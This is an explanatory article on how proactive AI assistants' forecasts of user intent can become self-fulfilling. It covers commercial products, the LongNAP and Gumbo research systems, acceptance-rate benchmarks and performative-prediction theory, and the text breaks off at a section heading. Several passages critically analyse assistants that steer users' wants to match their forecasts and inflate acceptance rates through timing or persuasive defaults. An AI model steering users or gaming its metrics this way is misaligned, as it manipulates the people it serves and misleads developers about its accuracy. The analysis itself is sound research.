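# When an assistant's forecasts of user intent end up shaping that intent

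## What intent forecasts are and how they can come true by being acted on

A personal AI assistant spends much of its time predicting what its user will want next, and the newest assistants also act on those predictions before the user asks for anything. Often this only saves the user some trouble. But acting on a prediction can also cause the user to want what the assistant predicted, and then the prediction comes true for a reason that has little to do with how well the assistant knew the user.

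Suppose an assistant predicts that its user will order a takeaway on Friday evening. At six o'clock it sends her a notification offering the usual curry from the usual restaurant, with her address and card details filled in and a single button to order. She taps the button. The prediction has come true, but we can't tell from the order alone whether she already wanted a takeaway or the notification gave her the idea.

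We can't tell that from the tap, because we don't know what she would have done on the same Friday if the phone had stayed dark. Her *intent* is what she means to do next, which may be settled (curry, from that place, at seven), vague (something easy) or not yet formed. An *intent forecast* is the assistant's prediction of what she will want or do. Her *unaided intent* is what she would have wanted or done if the assistant had not acted on its forecast. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true, wholly or partly, because someone made it known or acted on it. It would be partly self-fulfilling if she was already leaning towards a takeaway and the button prompted her to order. A forecast that the assistant keeps to itself can't be self-fulfilling, so if she orders the curry anyway, the forecast was correct but didn't influence her.

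### Four things one tap can mean

At least four different things may have happened on that Friday.

- She had already decided on the curry. The button spared her a few minutes of scrolling and typing, and the same food would have arrived without it.
- She had meant to cook the vegetables in the fridge, and a minute after ordering she would still say that cooking was the better plan. The curry was one tap away and she was tired. Her behaviour changed and her wants did not.
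- She had meant to cook, saw the curry, and now wants the curry. If a friend asked, she would say so quite sincerely.
- She hadn't thought about dinner at all. There was no plan for the assistant to serve or to displace, and the forecast supplied one.

Having no plan yet is probably very common, and it is part of the commercial case for these products. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) argues that people who can ask an assistant for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. Many also don't know where to begin, which Siegler calls the "blank page" problem. Siegler thinks assistants can solve both problems by contacting the user first. That seems right about product design, but it also means the assistant will sometimes forecast an intent that does not exist yet, so the forecast can't be accurate or inaccurate at that moment. The user may still have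 an unaided intent in the wider sense, because she would have eaten something eventually, perhaps a curry.

Real cases also don't fit the list neatly, because a forecast is usually more specific than the user's intent. The user may have decided to get a takeaway without thinking about which one. The order the assistant prepares then serves her intent not to cook, but it also settles the dish, restaurant and price, which she hadn't yet considered. Whether the assistant "predicted her intent" depends on whether that means her intent not to cook or the details of the order.

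The assistant's developer can see a log of that evening, which records a forecast (takeaway, Friday, six o'clock), an action (order prepared) and a response (accepted after so many seconds). These entries are the same in all four situations, so any accuracy score computed from them counts four hits. To tell the situations apart, the developer would need to know what the user would have done without the button on the screen, and nobody observed that because the button was there. A cancelled order or an irritated message sometimes gives a clue, but a user who came to want the curry will probably rate it as highly as one who had wanted it since lunchtime.

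Only the case where she had already decided on the curry is plainly a success, because the assistant identified her aim and helped her reach it with less effort. The other cases aren't necessarily failures. People are often glad to be pointed to a dish they had never tried, and someone with no dinner plans may be happy to get one. Even acting against a plan can turn out well. If she had planned to stay on the sofa and the assistant had prepared a gym booking, she might thank it on Saturday. But calling any of these outcomes good requires a standard other than the forecast coming true, such as what she thinks of the choice later or whether it served her longer-term aims, because her tap is the thing being judged.

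### How far the assistant goes, and what happens afterwards

An assistant can act on a forecast at three depths.

In the takeaway case, the assistant can make a suggestion with a line of text such as "Curry tonight?" The user still has to open the app, choose and pay. The suggestion mostly affects what she is thinking about.

The assistant can prepare the predicted choice, for example by filling a basket with a meal and showing the user one button to order it. The options then also differ in effort, because the predicted meal takes one tap while cooking or ordering from anywhere else takes as much work as before.

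The assistant can also execute, placing the order itself and telling her that dinner is on its way unless she cancels. If she does nothing, the predicted outcome now happens. At this depth the forecast can hardly fail in the ordinary sense, because the curry arrives whatever she had in mind, and the only response left to log is whether she objected. A developer who counts silence as acceptance will count a user who didn't see the message in time as satisfied.

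Some products let the user choose how far the assistant goes on its own. AWS's *Amazon Quick announces autonomous agents, multi-dataset analytics, and redesigned activity feed* (2026) describes a setting in Quick, Amazon's assistant for office work, that ranges "from step-by-step approval to broad goal-based execution". The setting applies to tasks that users describe, but the same kind of control also makes sense for tasks that originate with the assistant.

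This matters mainly because each Friday's response goes into a log, and the assistant is retrained on that log before it makes later forecasts. Say the assistant starts with a weak guess, based on a couple of takeaways in the spring. It prepares an order and she taps to accept it. Her history now includes one more Friday takeaway, so next week's guess is firmer, which may justify a more prominent notification or a deeper kind of action. After two months the log accurately describes her as someone who orders in on Fridays when she has this assistant, but a developer could easily assume she would do the same without it.

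"Retraining" here includes both a company updating its model on many users' logs and an assistant adding a line about Friday curries to its notes on one user, then consulting those notes the next week. The second kind of update is quicker and needs no training run, but it completes the feedback loop for that user just as well.

The loop does not have to keep reinforcing itself. If she dismisses the notification three weeks in a row, a reasonable predictor will lower its estimate that she wants curry. But the log alone is poor evidence of whether the assistant created the habit, because it would look exactly the same if she had wanted curry every Friday anyway.

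### What proactive assistants did by late 2026

A *proactive assistant* is one that offers or does things before the user asks. By December 2026 several large companies had one on the market or in preview. Their announcements are fairly clear about what each assistant observes, what it prepares and when it stops to ask for permission.

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent for the general public. It works across the apps a person connects and learns from their conversations. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can make suggestions unprompted and act on details the person mentioned only once, but it checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta's examples are close to the takeaway case. Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a menu for their dinner party. Saving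 a recipe shows only a vague intent to cook it, since plenty of people save recipes they will never cook. By making a grocery list, Muse treats the saved recipe as a plan, and having the list presumably makes the person more likely to cook it.

OpenAI's dots followed on September 29. They are always-on agents inside ChatGPT, each with its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps. According to the Japanese edition of the launch text, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), their real value lies in delivering finished work before the user has thought to ask for it. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can monitor ongoing work and "suggest or complete next steps". It asks for approval before sensitive actions. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Plus users in the United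 States also got Wallet, which completes purchases within ChatGPT once the user approves them.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples that differ considerably in how easily a forecast could fulfill itself. In one, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nearly everyone wants $300 back, so the forecast is very likely right, and it is easy to guess that the user would have claimed the money without the dot's help had she known about the price drop. In another, a dot monitors property websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Preferences about where to live are often half-formed, and the apartments the dot picks may help form them.

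Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, by waitlist, for paying subscribers in the United States. Duet watches the user's connected apps, sends a short brief each morning on the most important items, and writes during the day when something needs attention. It also carries out tasks the user hands over, from scheduling meetings to building web apps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) states that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. A classifier, a separate model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable, must also approve them, to stop steps the user didn't ask for. Duet itself judges what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first.

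Google's CC is older and more cautious. It began in December 2025 as an experiment that reads a person's Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the wider web, and emails them a briefing called "Your Day Ahead" every morning. Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025) says it also prepares email drafts and calendar links so that the user can act quickly. According to Google Labs' *CC*, it may draft emails without being asked, but it adds events directly to the calendar only on request. The original version could send email only to its user. In September 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced a version for households. Up to six people can connect to it, and it sees only what each of them chooses to share, according to *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* (Lilly, 2026). With permission, it pre-fills registration forms and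 creates shared documents. *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* (Blake, 2026) reports Google's assurance that it takes no outside action without permission.

The most recent example is a proactive feature for AWS Quick that went into preview on November 30. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) had already introduced a briefing that refreshes three times a day and agents that keep monitoring while the user's laptop is closed. The new feature starts from the user's projects and priorities and looks for relevant changes in email, meetings, chats, documents, dashboards and news. It also covers meetings the user missed and conversations they were never part of. It then drafts the follow-up work in the user's writing style and rates its urgency. oaoage's *AWS Quick の先回り機能（Preview）* (2026) summarizes the announcement and repeats its example,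 in which new prices come out and Quick revises a proposal the user had promised someone. Quick shows its sources and sends nothing without approval.

So for anything with consequences outside the user's own screen, these products mostly prepare an action and wait for approval. This protects against an assistant that emails someone's boss on a wrong guess. It does much less about self-fulfilling forecasts, because the approving tap is open to the same four readings as in the takeaway case. A user who approves a draft reply in her own style may have meant to write that reply, but she may equally have meant to say no, or not to answer until Monday. Before there is a draft to approve, the assistant has also made forecasts that no one signs off on, by choosing which email deserved a draft and which tasks the morning briefing would put first or leave out.

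The companies differ on whether they use people's responses for training. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, so for those who don't opt out, responses shaped by a forecast can help train the models that make later forecasts. Google Labs states that CC's data does not train Google's foundational generative models. CC does collect reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the foot of every email, according to its help page, and users can teach CC about themselves by replying to it. OpenAI describes dots as learning continuously from feedback and picking up the user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. A preference that a dot picks up this way may be one the user already had or one she acquired from earlier suggestions.

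## How assistants learn to predict a user's next step

Companies that sell proactive assistants rarely explain how their models learned to forecast users' actions, but academic groups publish how theirs did. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes one academic system, LongNAP, in detail. LongNAP learned to predict a person's next eight actions on their phone from the previous sixteen. Each action is recorded as a short description in ordinary English, such as opening the mail app and reading a message, and covers about fifteen seconds on average, so LongNAP forecasts roughly the next two minutes of screen time.

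### From screenshots to a forecast

People don't want to write down what they are doing every fifteen seconds, so researchers built NAPsack, a tool that labels their actions from screenshots. It discards frames in which little has changed, splits the rest into batches, and has a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) write a caption for each action. The screenshots came from an existing research archive of 257 adults' phone activity. The researchers picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day and took one month of screenshots from each. That gave them 1.9 million screenshots, covering 1,837 hours of screen time, and about 360,000 captioned actions.

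These captions are the ground truth for everything that follows, and they are somewhat noisy. In a separate test on computer recordings, captions that NAPsack generated from compressed screenshots scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human descriptions. They scored 0.70 when the tool also had keyboard and mouse input, which the phone archive lacks. The captions also cover only what appeared on screen, so they usually leave out why the person did something and whether anything had prompted them.

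LongNAP makes each forecast in two phases, called reasoning to retrieve and reasoning to predict. In the paper's example, a researcher has just opened some difficult reviews of a manuscript. In the first phase, the model writes a short note on what might come next (the user may revise the manuscript) and uses it to search a memory of its earlier notes and observations about that person. The search might return notes that this researcher puts off writing, prefers Slack and likes to divide work among co-authors. In the second phase, the model uses those notes to revise its guess. It now predicts that the researcher will scroll through the experiment dashboard, open Slack and message the co-authors about what still needs doing.

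LongNAP learns from what the person does after each forecast. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the eight actions LongNAP predicted with the next eight the person took and scores their similarity between 0 and 1. LongNAP makes four attempts at each forecast, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. The note behind the best attempt goes into the memory, where later searches can find it.

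Each of the 20 people had a separate LongNAP model, trained on the first two weeks of their data and tested on the fourth week. The mean score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant examples from the person's history. The small open model that underlies LongNAP scored 0.21 with ordinary fine-tuning. Both the written reasoning and the memory search seem to matter, since in tests on five of the users the score fell to 0.30 without the reasoning and to 0.32 without the search.

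A forecast that scores 0.5 has the same main actions as the real sequence, though details or order may differ. LongNAP reached that level in 17.1% of its forecasts. Its confidence was measured by sampling twenty forecasts for the same moment and checking how closely they agreed. Among the most confident tenth, 25.9% reached 0.5. Scores also varied between participants. The model for one participant, who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, scored 0.46, while another participant's scored 0.30.

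That is a good result for a task with thousands of possible answers, and the authors suspect it is a lower bound, because their budget ran out before all the models had stopped improving. But even among the most confident forecasts, about three in four were wrong. An assistant that acted on all of them would often prepare something the user had no plan to do, which is when acting can change what happens.

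### Why the reward was safe in the study

The recordings run from March 16 to April 12, 2021, about five years before the paper came out, so LongNAP's predictions could not have influenced what the people in them did.

This matters because a model can predict someone well by *learning*, which means fitting the forecast to the person, or by *steering*, which means changing the person to fit the forecast. A reward for matching what the user did next doesn't distinguish between them, but steering is impossible with five-year-old recordings, so none of the 0.38 can come from it. The model could still have found ways to raise the judge's scores without predicting better, and longer training runs may be prone to this, according to the paper. As a check, two authors compared outputs by hand, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons with other methods.

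Phones had already influenced some of the intent in the recordings. In 2021 they sent notifications and recommended videos, and the data doesn't distinguish someone who opened Instagram because of an alert from someone who opened it unprompted. LongNAP could learn to predict the effects of these influences, but its forecasts couldn't have caused them.

### What changes when the model runs on a live user

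Shaikh and colleagues also released two extensions. The first, powerNAP, trains LongNAP continuously. NAPsack watches the user and adds captioned actions to a queue, and LongNAP trains on them as they arrive, without ever resetting the memory. The researchers chose continuous training because people change, and a model that stops learning will gradually go out of date. The second, SleepWalk, is a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an off-the-shelf computer-use agent, which carries them out.

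Either extension could run without rewarding the model for steering the user. powerNAP on its own can't influence a user who never sees its forecasts. SleepWalk with a fixed model could influence the user, but the model wouldn't learn from doing so. The problem arises if a developer combines the two, because the model would then help produce the labels that train it. This is an inference from the design. powerNAP is presented as a demo and SleepWalk as a simple version of an assistant, and no reported experiment combines them.

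In the earlier example of the researcher with bad reviews, LongNAP predicts a message to the co-authors, and SleepWalk opens Slack and drafts one in the right channel. NAPsack takes a screenshot and captions it as opening Slack and writing to the co-authors. The judge compares the caption with the forecast and gives a high score. If the agent's clicks aren't labeled as its own, LongNAP is rewarded for predicting what SleepWalk did, even though the researcher may have been away from the computer.

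A careful developer would filter those clicks out. The case is harder when the researcher comes back, finds the draft and sends it. She made that click herself but, like the tap on the takeaway order, it doesn't show what she would have done without the draft.

Suppose LongNAP predicted four things a user might do after bad reviews of her paper: message her co-authors, reread the reviews, return to YouTube or edit the paper. The assistant acts on the first prediction by drafting a message to her co-authors. If she uses the draft, what she does that afternoon matches that prediction more closely than it otherwise would have. The prediction then scores better against the other three, so training makes it more likely next time. The note behind it (she contacts her co-authors soon after bad news) also goes into a memory that nobody resets. If she dismisses the draft, training pushes the other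 way, but repeated retraining can still settle on a model that looks accurate on behaviour it helped to produce, even when a better model is available.

The paper's own concern is somewhat different. A model that does whatever the user would do next may not be helpful, because someone who habitually procrastinates may not want help procrastinating. The paper compares this to filter bubbles on social media, where people mostly see what they already agree with, and to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear. In the procrastination case, the forecast is correct from the start, and the harm comes from making a habit easier that the user would rather lose. A combined system could have both problems at once, since it would treat the extra procrastination as further evidence of what the user is like.

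### Gumbo and its notes on the user

An earlier system from an overlapping team had a working assistant and live users. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that watches a person's screen and keeps a list of written statements about them, each with a confidence score. A wedding invitation on the screen might produce the statement "User is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence, and a much less confident one that the user needs to rent a suit. The model revises its statements as it observes more. In one of the paper's examples, it gives a confidence of 6 out of 10 to the statement that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the revised statement is that ice cream recipes regularly distract them, with a confidence of 10.

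The assistant, Gumbo, uses these statements to think up suggestions and to decide which are worth an interruption. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would find some value in a suggestion, $B$ the benefit if so, $C_{FP}$ the cost of interrupting for nothing, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Gumbo interrupts when

$$pB - (1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN},$$

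which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

For example, with a benefit of 6 and costs of 3 and 1, it would speak up whenever $p$ is above 0.3. A language model estimates all these quantities from the statements about the user.

The rule has no separate term for what the user would have done anyway. The estimate of $B$ could account for that in principle, but Gumbo often got it wrong. Five people tried Gumbo, which observed them silently for 24 hours and then made suggestions for four days. Participants gave a quarter of the suggestions a 6 or 7 out of 7. A recurring complaint about the poorer ones was that they proposed things the person was already finishing or had already done. Those were excellent forecasts of unaided intent but useless as suggestions. People tended to be more excited by suggestions that addressed things they hadn't thought of. So a developer who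 trains on ratings will push an assistant away from forecasting what people were going to do and towards changing it. Users may well be glad of that, but a high rating is then poor evidence that the assistant predicted what they wanted.

Two episodes from the study show how different such changes can be. One participant had a podcast recommended by their adviser at the top of their to-do list but had never played it. Gumbo produced an outline relating it to the participant's research. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the nudge led to hours of absorbed work. This participant already had the intent, and the suggestion prompted them to act on it. Another participant watched game streams on Twitch, and Gumbo recommended new streamers who played the same character. The participant explored them and watched their content. This participant already had a general taste for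 such streams, but presumably had not intended to watch those particular streamers before the suggestion.

After either episode, the new behaviour is on the screen, and Gumbo's model takes in whatever is on the screen. It also turns a thumbs-up or thumbs-down into a sentence and takes that in like any other observation. The model could in principle link the streamers to its own earlier recommendation and discount them, but the paper doesn't describe a step for doing so. An error in a separate test on email suggests that discounting is hard. One participant found that the model had inferred their interests from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence. The model had treated something another person sent as evidence of what the user cared about, and it could make the same mistake with the assistant's suggestions.

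### How an accepted suggestion becomes proof of prior intent

Suppose 20% of users would have ordered a takeaway on a given evening without prompting, and all of them accept when the assistant offers one. If the offer also persuades a quarter of the other 80%, then 40% of users accept. A developer who counts every acceptance as an intent the assistant detected will believe that 40% of users already wanted a takeaway, which is twice the true figure.

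When an assistant makes a poor suggestion, it can learn from the user's rejection, but when it stays silent, it cannot observe whether the user needed help. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this selective feedback in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field. An assistant that treats acceptance as its reward will therefore favour moments when people accept easily. Tang and colleagues also warn that a high acceptance rate can come from "persuasive defaults" or from choosing easy users.

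The problem can arise even when researchers label the data afterwards. *Deep Personalization*, a 2026 paper on on-device assistants, has a language model search a person's history for moments when an assistant should have offered help. Its prompt counts later use of ChatGPT or an agent as evidence of an earlier need. That makes sense if the person turned to ChatGPT unprompted. But if she plans dinner with ChatGPT on Fridays because an assistant suggested it a month ago, the labeller may mark five o'clock on Friday as a moment of unmet need, and the next assistant will learn to offer help then.

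Once a user accepts an assistant's proposal, the assistant may also stop asking. In a test case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a user mentions that she is free and that Marta from painting class has invited her to an open house. The assistant says it will accept for her, and will accept future invitations directly whenever her calendar is empty. The next invitation is to birthday drinks with Kevin from work. The assistant should accept without asking if she agreed to the proposal, but should ask her first if she never acknowledged it.

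Her agreement to the rule seems to count as permission, but it is weak evidence of what she wants, because agreeing to a convenient rule doesn't show much about whether she would like an evening with Kevin. Six months later, her calendar will be full of accepted invitations, and a model that learns from it will accurately predict that she accepts invitations.

One remedy is to estimate need and acceptance separately. *PRISM* (2026) estimates the probability that the user needs help at this point and the probability that she will accept the suggestion if the assistant makes it. A suggestion with low need and high acceptance would at least look suspicious. But both estimates come from a model calibrated on judgments of past cases, so the estimate of need is only as good as those judgments. If the judges inferred need from acceptance, the two estimates would no longer be separate.

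### How researchers score proactive agents

Some benchmarks measure prediction by how often users accept an assistant's proposals. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants on users simulated by GPT-5-mini. Claude had the highest direct acceptance rate, 72.1%, and the lowest rejection rate, 7.8%, which the paper takes to show that its proposals closely match the simulated user's intent. That reading is fair if the simulated user has a definite goal before the proposal arrives and rejects anything that doesn't serve it, but neither condition is safe to assume with real people.

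Proactivity-Gym, described by Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, has a stricter design. They wrote ten scenarios of seven to ten simulated days each, with three versions of the user who differ in how much they like to delegate. They also wrote the user's hidden needs in advance. In one case the user asks only about a software error, but a calendar entry and an earlier message together imply that an experiment must finish before a meeting. An agent gets separate scores for finding and doing useful work, for scheduling it sensibly, and for trust, which includes not going further without approval than the user wants. Of nine models tested in various set-ups, Claude Opus 5 did best on useful work, with 65.1 out of 100. It scored 51.7% on scheduling, where every other model scored below 20%.

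In the gym, a fixed set of rules decides whether a simulated user approves a request, based on the action the agent proposes, the time, the user's preferences and how earlier interactions went. A language model only words the reply. The agent therefore can't persuade the user or give her a need that the authors didn't write, so its score for useful work is much better evidence that it found a real need than an acceptance rate would be. For the same reason, an agent with a strong tendency to steer users could go undetected in the gym.

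Oh and colleagues also put scenarios to 30 participants. They were willing to accept correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with a task they were in the middle of, but 97.8% of the time when the agent did the work during a quiet period, even though the result needed correcting. An assistant that learned to wait for quiet periods could greatly improve its acceptance rate without better understanding what its user wants.

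Most existing tests, like LongNAP's, cannot detect an assistant's influence on the user. Eight of the thirteen benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues tabulate use fixed cases or replay recorded data, so the agent's actions cannot change what the user does later. None of the thirteen includes a comparison that would identify what an assistant adds over the long term. Tang and colleagues argue that tests should measure the value of acting compared with staying silent.

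Tao An's survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* approaches a similar problem through timing. An organizes the literature around the rule that an assistant should step in only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. Mobile health researchers can already learn such a rule from live users, because they randomize whether a prompt is sent at each decision point and measure its effect on a validated short-term outcome. General-purpose assistants have no equivalent outcome, and An concludes that developers have no shared, validated reward for training them to be proactive.

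## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy correctly with theory and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority changes what people do, which changes the outcome. If a respected institute announces that the wheat price will rise, farmers may plant more wheat and the price may fall. If the institute allows for this and announces a smaller rise, the farmers will change their plans again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, retell Morgenstern's argument and use the word *performativity* for the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. An assistant that prepares a takeaway order because it forecast one has the same problem with a single user.

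### Why some published forecast can still be right

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, asked whether some forecast would equal the outcome it causes, given that publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Let $\hat y$ be the published forecast and $y$ the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let $R$ be the function that relates them, so that $y = R(\hat y)$. The forecast is correct if $\hat y = R(\hat y)$, which makes it a *fixed point* of $R$.

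Such a forecast always exists if $R$ is continuous (has no jumps). The graph of $R$ is a curve in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. When the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This follows from the intermediate value theorem, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

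The theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster would have to know $R$, including how much people believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters may never learn this. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people are "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do. If nearly everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. A user with no dinner plans is in a loosely similar position, since a forecast that reaches her may settle her plans.

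Two further gaps in the theorem matter for assistants. There may be several correct forecasts, and a correct one may be far from what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast.

### A user with two correct forecasts

Take the Friday takeaway again, with numbers made up for illustration. The forecast is now a probability $p$, and $R(p)$ is the share of Fridays on which the user orders when the assistant's forecast is $p$. Unaided, she orders on 40% of Fridays. When the assistant prepares the order, she orders on 70%. The assistant prepares it whenever its forecast exceeds 50%, so

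$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.4 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ 0.7 & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Forecasts of 40% and 70% are both correct. If the assistant forecasts 40%, it leaves her alone and she orders on 40% of Fridays. If it forecasts 70%, it prepares the order and she orders on 70% of them. Both forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any correct forecast exists here, because $R$ jumps at 50%.

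The assistant's first guess determines which forecast it ends up with. Suppose it watches her for many Fridays, then replaces its forecast with the rate it observed. If it starts at 45%, it prepares nothing, observes 40% and stays there. If it starts at 55%, it prepares the order, observes 70% and stays there. A ten-point difference between two weak guesses has led to a thirty-point difference in her behavior, and the developer would see nothing wrong in either log.

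When the assistant updates on fewer Fridays, its estimate can cross the threshold by chance. If it updates after ten Fridays, a user who orders on 40% of Fridays will order on six or more of them about 17% of the time, and the assistant will start preparing orders. A user who orders on 70% will order on five or fewer about 15% of the time, and the assistant will stop. If it updates once a year instead, these chances fall to about 5% and 0.2%. The second falls much further because 70% is twice as far from the threshold as 40% is. Across many such users, each yearly update would move about one in twenty of those at the lower rate to the higher one, and almost none in the other direction.

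### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution and the developer looks for the model that fits it best. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the *distribution map* $\mathcal D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that appears once the developer deploys that model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss $\ell$ on those data:

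$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model. In the takeaway case, 40% and 70% are both stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them, even if another model would have a lower loss on the data it would produce. A developer can check stability using only data from the deployed model, but to check optimality she would need to know how every alternative would have affected the user.

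The main theorem concerns a developer who repeatedly retrains on data collected after deploying the latest model. It assumes that the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters and $\beta$-smooth, and that the distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

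For one user and one forecast, the assumptions mean roughly this:

- *Sensitivity* limits how strongly she responds. If the forecast rises by one percentage point, her order rate moves by at most $\varepsilon$ points.
- *Strong convexity* means that one forecast fits any given log best, and that the loss curves upwards around it at a rate of at least $\gamma$.
- *Smoothness* means that the slope of the loss changes only gradually, by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the forecast or the data. Together with strong convexity, it prevents a small change in her behaviour from causing a large change in the best-fitting forecast.

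With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, meaning that a one-point change in the forecast must shift the user's intent by less than one point.

An assistant without a threshold could meet this condition. Suppose it displays takeaways more prominently when its forecast is higher and recipes more prominently when its forecast is lower. A user who would order on 60% of Fridays unaided moves three tenths of the way from her own rate towards the forecast, so $R(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p$. If the assistant starts with a poor guess of 90%, she orders on 69% of Fridays. After the next two rounds of retraining, she orders on 62.7% and then 60.8%. With further retraining, the forecast approaches her unaided rate of 60%.

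In the takeaway case, moving the forecast from 50% to 50.1% moves the user by thirty points, so no value of $\varepsilon$ below 1 is large enough. Thresholds like this are common where a prediction leads to a yes-or-no decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra support to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation at that cutoff. Gumbo also uses a threshold to decide when to interrupt.

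Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold, or if $\varepsilon$ is at or above $\gamma/\beta$.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering by comparing a new model $\theta$ with the model $\varphi$ that produced the current data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal D(\varphi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal D(\varphi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

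The learning term is the new model's loss on people as they are now. The steering term is the change in that loss once they respond to the new model.

For the takeaway user, the loss can be the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with an order counting as 1 and no order as 0. Lower is better. If she orders at rate $r$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

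$$(p - r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows her rate $r$ exactly. It is greatest when $r$ is 50%. Let $\varphi$ be the 40% forecast, which does not change her behavior.

| Forecast | Her order rate under it | Score on the undisturbed user | Steering | Score after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
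| 70% | 70% | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

A developer who compares the two models by their scores after deployment will choose the 70% forecast, since 0.21 beats 0.24. But that forecast is 0.09 worse than the other at predicting what the user would do unaided. Steering the user improves its score by 0.12, which more than makes up for that, because ordering on 70% of Fridays is more predictable than ordering on 40%.

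This calculation needs her unaided rate, which a developer who has only run the 70% model doesn't have. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call this a lack of coverage, since data from one model can't show how people respond to forecasts it never makes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the standard framework also leaves out the case where the developer deploys nothing, so it can't define the effect of deployment itself. In the takeaway case, the assistant happens to leave the user alone at any forecast of 50% or less. If it sent "Curry tonight?" even at low forecasts, none of its models would produce data on the undisturbed user, and the developer would have to withhold the assistant's actions at random to get that data.

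In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a developer can generalise from an app's existing users to potential ones when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case they analyse, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. A model can then look accurate on its training data because it influenced the people the data describe, and still be wrong about everyone else.

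### A user for whom no forecast is right

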